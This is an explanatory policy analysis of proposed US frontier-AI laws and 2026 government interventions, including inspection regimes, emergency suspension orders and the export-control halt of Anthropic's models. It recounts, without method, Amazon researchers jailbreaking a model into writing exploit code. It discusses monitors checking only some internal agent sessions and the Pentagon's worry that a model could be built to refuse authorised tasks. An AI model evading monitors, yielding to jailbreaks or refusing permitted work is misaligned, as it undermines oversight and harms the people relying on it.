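| China's 2023 measures | Inspectors demand explanations of data and algorithms | Correction, with further training as a named remedy | Suspension of the service |

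## How proposed American AI laws would divide the two powers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the two powers to different bodies. Licensed private assessors would inspect the biggest AI developers, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Three Republicans and three Democrats, including Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

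The duties would grow with the size of the developer. Any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A large developer must also publish a safety framework, comply with it and hire an auditor every year. To count as large, it must have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years and had revenue above $50 million. A very large developer, with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, must also hire a private assessor called an independent verification organisation (IVO). A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the rules and license the IVOs.

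The bill would require developers to report loss of control of a frontier model even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would therefore have had a much clearer duty to report the Hugging Face breach than it had under California law, provided the models involved exceeded the compute threshold. The Under Secretary may raise that threshold but not lower it, so only Congress could extend the bill to dangerous models trained with less compute.

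### Following a framework and having an adequate one

In the yearly compliance audit, a third party checks whether a developer has followed its own framework. In the IVO assessment, a licensed organisation judges whether the framework, the company's governance and its safeguards are good enough. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to reviewing 5% of the sessions in which AI agents work on its internal network. If the auditor finds from the logs that staff reviewed 5%, the company passes the audit. The IVO might still conclude that 5% is far too little for agents that can break into other computers.

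The IVO's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets it if its safeguards ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. If an IVO only compared expected values, a model with anticipated benefits of $20 billion and a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would pass, because the expected loss is $10 billion. An IVO that put the chance at 3% would fail the same model. The standard also allows more valuable models to be more dangerous. A model with anticipated benefits of $100 billion would pass even with a 9% chance of causing the same disaster.

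The developer chooses its IVO, so it could look for one with optimistic methods, though licensing limits this. To get a licence, an applicant must submit a plan covering its benchmarks, methods and staff qualifications, and the Under Secretary must find every element adequate. The applicant must also show that it is independent of the AI industry. Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for independent verification, welcomed the bill as a way to build a competitive market of verifiers. Competition could improve their methods, but verifiers might compete by being lenient. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on how many IVOs exist and how independent they are.

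### What the assessors and officials could see

Both kinds of reviewer would get "timely access" to the records, systems and staff they reasonably need. A developer that let an IVO speak only to people on an approved list would have trouble complying. The EU's rules on general-purpose models, by contrast, give officials no right to summon employees.

Developers may impose security measures on both the compliance auditor and the IVO. They may require the compliance auditor to read documents on the premises, and may restrict note-taking and the copying or removal of material. The IVO has stronger protection, because security measures imposed on it must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and it must describe any material limit on its access in its report.

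The developer publishes a redacted version of the IVO's report within 30 days. It may remove only what is reasonably necessary to protect interests such as trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and privacy. It may also make redactions to protect its "risk-prevention mechanisms", which could allow it to remove the description of a safeguard that failed. The developer must explain the nature of each redaction, and the Under Secretary can review any that an official considers too broad.

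The Under Secretary and the Attorney General may see the full report and its underlying material on request. The text is inconsistent about the compliance audit. One clause entitles them only to a redacted report, but another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions.

Officials would have no express right to test a model themselves. They could order an extra assessment by an IVO, but only of a very large developer. The Secretary could therefore suspend a smaller company's model with no guaranteed way to examine it first, and would have to rely on incident reports, published documents and any compliance audit.

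### Thirty days after a critical report

Suppose an IVO finds that a developer's monitors check only 20% of its internal agents' sessions. The IVO recommends checking every session and cutting off the agents' internet access until the monitors can do so.

On day 0, the IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer cannot soften the findings before the government sees them. By day 14, the developer must tell the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do. The developer replies that it will check 60% of sessions within two months but will keep the internet access because its research depends on it.

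The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether this is enough. On day 21 the IVO answers that it is not. By day 30 the developer must send the Under Secretary its framework, a summary of the main findings and the IVO's opinion.

By day 30 the developer must also publish the redacted report, but it need not publish its reply or the IVO's opinion of that reply. The public could therefore read that an IVO had recommended cutting off internet access without learning that the developer had refused. State attorneys general may choose to receive the IVO's reports, but the bill does not entitle them to the developer's response either.

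The bill requires a regular report only every six months, so the next one might not come for another five months. The Under Secretary could order an assessment sooner to check what the developer had changed. An IVO must also report within seven days if it concludes that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. The developer then has seven days to reply, and the government must receive that reply, with the IVO's opinion, by day 21.

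### When a recommendation becomes an instruction

The developer in this example has broken no clear duty. The bill sets penalties for failing to hire an IVO, refusing it access or missing a deadline, but none for rejecting its advice. A developer that replies on day 14 that it will change nothing pays no fine, while one that adopts every recommendation but doesn't reply until day 24 could owe $10 million, because each day of a violation can bring a separate fine of up to $1 million.

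Other passages suggest that the advice might be binding. One refers to "corrective action obligations", and another requires an IVO to have a procedure for "prescribing" corrective action. The Under Secretary must also write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". Only IVOs hold licences under the bill, so the last phrase could mean that an IVO must correct its own failings or lose its licence. It could also mean that the Under Secretary may decide when a developer must follow an IVO's advice. Under *Loper Bright*, a court would choose between these readings without deferring to the agency. Congress could settle the matter by stating whether a developer may refuse a recommendation, and on what grounds.

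The Under Secretary could also impose binding requirements through the rules for safety frameworks. The Under Secretary sets minimum requirements for frameworks, and large developers must comply with the frameworks they publish. If a rule required every framework to forbid internal use of a model until certain tests were complete, the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce that ban against a developer. The fines would also be more effective than California's. A developer that broke its framework to avoid a $50 million delay could owe $60 million after 60 days. But the bill mostly requires a framework to explain how the company makes its decisions, so a court might not let the Under Secretary dictate those decisions.

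An IVO's licence also affects how forcefully it gives advice. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models the IVO has verified fail to achieve acceptable mitigation. The IVO can keep it by showing that it identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the failure occurred because the developer did not follow the recommendation. A cautious IVO would therefore recommend every precaution it could think of. It risks its licence by recommending too little, while the developer pays for unnecessary precautions. However, the developer can hire someone else next time, which discourages the IVO from recommending too much.

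The main penalty an IVO faces for poor work is losing its licence. The bill protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless a victim proves wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This would make it easier to recruit assessors, who could otherwise be bankrupted by one mistake. It would also leave injured people with little recourse against an IVO that was merely careless.

### Emergency orders

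If an IVO determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral. An emergency order may suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of the model, and it normally covers modified versions and later models trained largely on its outputs.

The finding may be easier to make than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to a disaster. Under a literal reading, the risk must be present or impending, but the disaster need not be close. A developer would argue that "imminent" must mean more than that, because otherwise the word would add nothing.

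The Secretary can issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. The table shows the longest timetable for an urgent case in which the Secretary acts the day after a referral.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The IVO determines that the risk is imminent |
| 3 | Deadline for the referral |
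| 4 | The Secretary serves a provisional order |
| 14 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 44 | Deadline for the Secretary's decision after the hearing |
| 49 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 139 | A final order issued on day 49 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

A developer could shorten this period by requesting a hearing at once, because a provisional order also lapses seven days after the Secretary's decision. To replace it with a final order, the Secretary must make a written finding based on stated facts. Each renewal lasts up to 90 days and needs a new finding.

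At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order and give the developer all the information behind it. The hearing officer may be someone the Secretary appointed. Courts cannot review a provisional order until a final order is issued, except on constitutional claims. The federal trial court in Washington, D.C., can then set the final order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful, and the developer can appeal. A developer may therefore wait up to 45 days before a judge considers whether the order was justified.

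An emergency order can direct engineering in detail. The Secretary may define a restriction by the presence or absence of "specified safeguards or security measures". An order could, for example, forbid the release of a model unless a particular type of classifier screens every request for code that exploits security flaws. This release condition would have almost the same effect as a design rule. The order must also describe any corrective action that would remove the danger.

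Even so, the developer keeps some choice of method, because the Secretary must lift the order if the model would no longer pose an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the developer achieved this in a different way. This resembles the British notices that allow an equally effective alternative. The developer would still have to convince the Secretary, who must respond within 14 days to a request to lift the order. Disobeying the order in the meantime could cost the developer $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke it could go to prison for up to ten years.

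No federal official, including the President, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure, so officials could not avoid the hearing by using a vaguer law. This restriction might not prevent orders on other grounds, such as the export-control order that led Anthropic to disable its most advanced models in June 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

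### Amodei's comparison with aviation

Anthropic has made three regulatory proposals of its own since June 2026. The first, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argued that disclosure rules were suitable when nobody knew what form the risks would take, but that AI now needed binding rules like those for cars, aircraft and drugs. He based the proposal mainly on the FAA. A government agency or authorised private organisations would test the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risks.

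Amodei's proposal resembles aircraft certification more in its testing requirement than in how the government decides on release. The developer must have its model tested, but the government can block the release only if it determines that the risk is unacceptable. If the evidence is unclear, the FAA keeps a new aircraft on the ground, whereas the AI model would probably be released. The proposed power is closer to the FAA's power to issue orders for aircraft already in service, which requires the agency to find an unsafe condition.

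Amodei favoured restraint because he thought regulators often lacked the information to weigh costs and benefits well. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He added that stricter measures might soon be necessary if the most powerful systems came to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft.

Anthropic's accompanying summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, set the compute threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. The proposal would cover companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending, and tie penalties to their global revenue.

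### A judge in October, an agency in November

By October, Anthropic was privately showing lawmakers a draft bill under which evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess AI developers and their models. Evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The Commerce Department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model, but could not suspend it itself. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that no other federal agency or official could do so either.

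The judge could act only on a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents AI companies have recently disclosed caused harm on that scale. The judge could still act, because the test concerns future harm, but the government would have to argue from near misses.

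Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The difference in speed may be small, since federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours. The bigger difference is who decides whether to halt a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary decides and a judge later checks whether the decision was reasonable, whereas under Anthropic's draft a judge would make the decision, perhaps after hearing experts from both sides. That protects developers from a hostile official, which is a concern for Anthropic because the administration has already banned it from the Pentagon. It also leaves a difficult technical decision to a judge who may know very little about AI.

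Amodei's November proposal went further than the October draft. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) lists five rules. Companies would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, undergo testing by the government or licensed third parties, and accept embedded evaluators. They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. The government could block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

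Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) summarises the blocking power as "subject to a defined administrative process", which suggests that an agency, not a judge, would decide. The waiting period would apply without officials having to prove that a model is dangerous. It would delay safe models as long as dangerous ones, but it would give evaluators time to examine them. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait of its own, much shorter than the one it wants Congress to require.

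*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for the plan outside Anthropic. Hot Air accuses Amodei of seeking rules that people connected with his company would administer. His motive does not determine whether a rule is good, but the accusation is a sound reason for strict conflict-of-interest rules. The FRONTIER Act bars a compliance auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, but leaves the details for IVOs to the Under Secretary. The Under Secretary's rules would need to cover personal ties and shared funders as well as contracts.

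Other critics doubt that assessments would restrain a company determined to evade them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports independent audits of risk reports but expects that xAI or Meta could game the reports if they chose to. He points out that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to satisfy California's law, in addition to its existing policy. An auditor who checks compliance with the weaker document would learn little. An IVO would learn more because it judges the company's actual governance and safeguards as well as the framework.

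### Other bills in Congress

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have drafted their own bill on catastrophic AI risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* In late July, Newsquawk, a financial news service, relayed a Punchbowl News report that the three had been close to an agreement but had put it on hold over disagreements with Anthropic. Newsquawk's commentary framed the choice as between a transparency regime and a regulator with standing authority to intervene. Complying with the first would add reporting costs, while complying with the second would limit how companies operate.

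An earlier Senate bill would have the government itself carry out inspections. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to take part and hand over materials such as code, training data and weights on request. A company that refused could not release its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. A bad test result would not itself block a release, so the ban on release would mainly enforce the right to inspect. In the House, Josh Gottheimer has also proposed a government review.

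The Ban Superintelligence Act takes the opposite approach, with Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders seeking to permanently outlaw what Casar calls AI "too powerful for humans to control". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that safety experts criticised Amodei's plan for failing to stop the most dangerous advances. Under a ban, Congress would make the main decision in advance, so no official would have to weigh harms against benefits, but someone would still have to decide which systems it covers. Waiting until a model had proved uncontrollable would be too late, so enforcement would require extensive inspection of training runs. Amodei replies that a pause would be infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build such systems first. He also says that AI can be built safely, but Mowshowitz objects that he does not explain why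 he believes this.

| Proposal | Who sees | Who decides | On what finding | Appeal or safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Auditors and IVOs; officials see reports | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Hearing, then a court after a final order |
| Amodei, June 2026 | A government agency or authorised testers | The government | Unacceptable risk in four areas | Protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions |
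| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Registered evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk from three specified causes | The judge must agree before any suspension |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Officials, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | The government | Unacceptable risk, or safeguards that lag behind capabilities | A defined administrative process |
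| Hawley–Blumenthal, 2025 | Department of Energy | Congress, through a ban in the statute | Failure to take part in testing | Ordinary court proceedings |

### Pre-emption

Congress can override (pre-empt) state laws on the same subject. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and enforce general laws. A broader discussion draft in June would have barred state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Grande (2026) in *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The FRONTIER Act, the July bill, has no expiry date.

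All three areas concern inspection. States could no longer require developers to get approval before releasing a model, because the bill treats approval as a form of outside verification. But a state law that forbade the release of unreasonably dangerous models, like the clause New York removed from its RAISE Act, would not clearly fall within any of the three areas. The bill might therefore leave states some power to direct developers while taking away the reports and audits they would need to judge when to use it. Developers would argue that a ban on releasing such models conflicts with the federal scheme, and a court might agree.

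The bill does not delay pre-emption, but it would give large developers up to a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks and hire auditors. Very large developers would have up to a year to hire an IVO after the first suitable one was licensed. California's framework duty and Illinois's audits could therefore lapse before their replacements existed, unless a court decided that "new" obligations exclude those already in force. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping each state duty in force until the federal one begins. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticises OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules as a sequence of steps with unstated prerequisites.

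Supporters of federal pre-emption want one set of rules. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte quotes a co-sponsor, Scott Peters, who prefers uniform standards to a patchwork of fifty. So far, state laws differ less than the word "patchwork" suggests. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and foreign rules up to June 2026, finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while the modest ones, which mirror what the industry already does, became law. A company that complies with New York's law has done most of the work needed to comply with California's. The stronger argument for pre-emption is that future state laws could require incompatible tests or audits.

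Anthropic's position on pre-emption has shifted. In June it opposed overriding state law unless Congress passed something at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. Its October draft would have replaced state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards, which states should be free to exceed in most areas. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they had followed every federal rule. The FRONTIER Act gives immunity to IVOs but not to developers.

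### Prospects in the new Congress

If the current Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce the bill again in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democratic leaders have joined calls for an AI law but may meet resistance from the White House.

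Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. To override a presidential veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans. Wiblin thinks that incident reporting, whistleblower protection and even "kill switches" might attract such majorities, and that Congress could attach AI rules to bills the President cannot easily refuse to sign.

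## How officials steer engineering without a safety order

No federal law yet lets American officials examine a frontier model before its release or stop one because it is unsafe. But in 2026 they tested unreleased models, delayed one launch, forced two models offline and tried to make a developer drop two restrictions on military use. They relied on the developers' consent, export-control law and the government's position as a customer.

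### Testing by consent

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It signed the first two with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed the office and renegotiated those agreements. *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that in May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models. Its operating budget is $15 million, but the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that it needs $84 million a year to carry out its tasks under the president's AI plan, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*.

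On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to AI models. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government up to 30 days of access to such a model before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. This access therefore comes before the first limited release, which may be well before the public launch.

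The order doesn't specify how much reviewers can access. It doesn't mention weights, training records or staff interviews, so reviewers see what the framework or a contract allows. It calls for confidentiality and intellectual property protection, but gives developers no rights they could enforce in court. Reviewers cannot use the order to block a release, because it expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. According to AI Central's *Free to Build*, an earlier draft reportedly included 90-day reviews, which the administration shelved after Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied against them.

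Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubts that release is the right time to test AI models. She told Axios in *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* that companies want to launch quickly, so they could easily rush anything they must do first. She would prefer quarterly assessments of the most capable models inside each company, whether or not the company plans to release them.

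### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the order. They share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that American officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before launch to find weaknesses.

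Amazon, which has invested heavily in Anthropic and sells access to its models, then found a way round them. Its researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios reports that Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was already close to the Mythos rollout because large banks planned to use the model. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, says the report made the White House worry about China's access to Mythos.

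At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to cut off every foreign national, including its foreign employees, from both models. Axios's sources say the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The demand took this form because American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, and the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the usual rules on public comment and judicial review, although a company can still bring constitutional claims. In practice, the power to restrict exports thus also became a way to recall a product from American customers. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5*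 (2026) calls this the first major use of export controls directly against AI models instead of chips or hardware.

Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), adds that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic was testing its own product while trying to get it back on sale, but if the results are right, the order did very little to limit access to these capabilities.

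Anthropic changed Fable anyway, working with the government to train a new classifier. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day.

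CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. In a letter to Anthropic that Reuters saw, Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on the release of "future models". Alberto's *Fable is Back* quotes another passage, in which the department reserves the right to consider a new licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Anthropic publicly promised officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing them.

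Nobody is known to have formally ordered Anthropic to install a classifier, but the company got its product back only after building one, so the episode had much the same effect as a design rule. It also increased the government's inspection power. Under the executive order, the government could only ask for early access to future models, but Anthropic now has a specific reason to grant it.

The halt probably also changed how other developers interpreted the government's requests. In late June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at officials' request. OpenAI said this restriction "should not become the long-term default", according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to the government "picking the customers". In July, after further negotiations, OpenAI announced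 a wide release, and Altman called the process very productive. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision, Axios reports, though Lutnick had used the word "approve" about Fable about a week earlier.

### The Pentagon and Claude's usage restrictions

The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, had pushed Anthropic in the opposite direction a few months earlier. The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024 under terms that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

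On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry for national defence, to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a risk under two separate procurement laws.

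The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million over two years, but the company feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone because contractors and other customers might also leave.

The government argued that elected leaders and military commanders, not private companies, should decide how the armed forces use lawful tools. It also said it could not trust Anthropic, because the company might alter a future model to suit its own moral views without telling the Pentagon. Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. It had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and it saw the designation as punishment for speaking out.

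Two courts have reached different results. In her 27 August *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Lin found that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied the company a hearing before penalizing it, and misapplied a statute aimed at sabotage by an adversary. The government's only written rationale was a four-page memo dated after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but held that it could not impose such broad penalties.

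Inspection also mattered to Lin's reasoning. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new version of Claude before the military uses it, and Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once it is in place. Lin noted that the government's record contained no explanation of why this testing would miss hidden biases. If the tests are good enough, officials could address the risk of tampering by examining each model instead of excluding the company.

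On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that this requires no malice. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority attributed the designation to the failed negotiations rather than to Anthropic's public statements. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions",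 according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. As of 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear it. Morse (2026) thinks it probably will, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* Contractors must still comply with the designation that the appeals court upheld, even though Lin struck down the other one.

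Seventeen former national security officials told the court that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Government officials punished Anthropic in February for restricting Claude too much, then took its models offline in June over safeguards they considered too weak.

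### Where persuasion becomes coercion

Officials may ask a company to do something they cannot order, and may argue for it forcefully. This becomes coercion when the company could reasonably believe the officials are threatening to use government power against it for refusing. The U.S. Supreme Court developed this distinction in two cases about speech.

*Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned a Rhode Island commission that wrote to book distributors listing titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban books or punish anyone, but its letters thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited to ask what they had done about the listed books, and one distributor stopped filling orders for them. The Supreme Court held that this was censorship, since people do not lightly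 ignore a public officer's veiled threats. It added that officials may still consult a business informally if they genuinely want to help it obey the law.

*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerned Maria Vullo, who ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which will soon oversee frontier AI developers. The National Rifle Association alleged that Vullo had told the insurance market Lloyd's she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. She had also urged banks and insurers in writing to reconsider their ties to the NRA. The Supreme Court unanimously let the lawsuit proceed. It considered the official's wording and tone, her regulatory authority, whether the listener perceived a threat, and whether she had mentioned adverse consequences, with no single factor being decisive. Such a ruling may not lead to compensation, and in 2025 a lower court held that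 Vullo was immune from the NRA's claim for damages.

The table applies these factors to the episodes of 2026 and to a bank examiner who gives advice without writing it down.

| Request | Power in the background | Stated consequence of refusing | Persuasion or coercion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early access under the executive order | None in the order itself | None | Persuasion |
| Limited launch of GPT-5.6 | Export controls, just used against a competitor | None publicly known | Unclear; depends on what officials said |
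| Anthropic's commitments on future models | Export controls | A possible new licence requirement | Coercion |
| "All lawful uses" of Claude | Procurement law and the Defense Production Act | Exclusion or compulsion, by a fixed hour | Coercion |
| A bank examiner's unwritten advice | Ratings, merger approvals and formal orders | Often none | Depends on the context |

Coercion in this sense can be legal. *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* forbid officials to use threats to suppress speech, and a request to block hacking tools may not involve constitutionally protected speech. Lin cited *Vullo* for the point that officials can violate the First Amendment by attacking a company's business relationships, but Lin's ruling relied on what Anthropic had said about its restrictions. A developer that quietly refused to remove a safeguard might find it harder to win on First Amendment grounds and would need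 to show that officials had exceeded their statutory powers or denied it a fair procedure.

The bank examiner is the hardest case. Suppose an examiner tells a bank's managers over lunch that she would be "more comfortable" if they stopped lending to a certain kind of business. She may be offering useful advice about a real risk, but the managers know that she helps set the bank's rating, so they may obey even if she makes no threat. If she is pointing out a likely breach of the law, her advice resembles the help that *Bantam Books* permits. If the law allows the loans and she objects only to the borrowers' politics, it looks much more like *Vullo*. A bank can appeal an important written finding within its regulator, but not a remark over lunch. If an agency could later suspend an AI model, its official embedded at the developer could have the same influence by remarking that a training run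 looked risky.

### What informality gains and loses

The best argument for informal dealing is speed. Anthropic and the government took 18 days to agree on a new classifier and restore both models, whereas the Pentagon litigation began on 9 March and continues. Officials could also adjust as they learned more, as when they returned Mythos to some American users before Fable went back on sale worldwide. A formal rule about jailbreaks would have taken months to write and might have been out of date by the time it took effect. Companies often prefer a private conversation to a public accusation, and are likely to share more if they don't expect to meet the same officials in court.

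But nobody had stated a standard that Fable had failed. Anthropic points out that the industry has no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is, so governments have no agreed point at which to act. Anthropic is drafting a measure with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on added capability. A source familiar with the dispute told Axios that such a framework might have prevented the export controls.

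Without a standard, officials' response to a safety finding can depend heavily on who reports it and to whom. Amazon's findings reached a Treasury secretary who already knew the product, and led to a shutdown within three days of launch. A smaller company that found a worse problem in another model might not have got a meeting. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety research group FAR.AI, called the arrangements "very ad hoc" and added that people are only as safe as the least safe model on the market.

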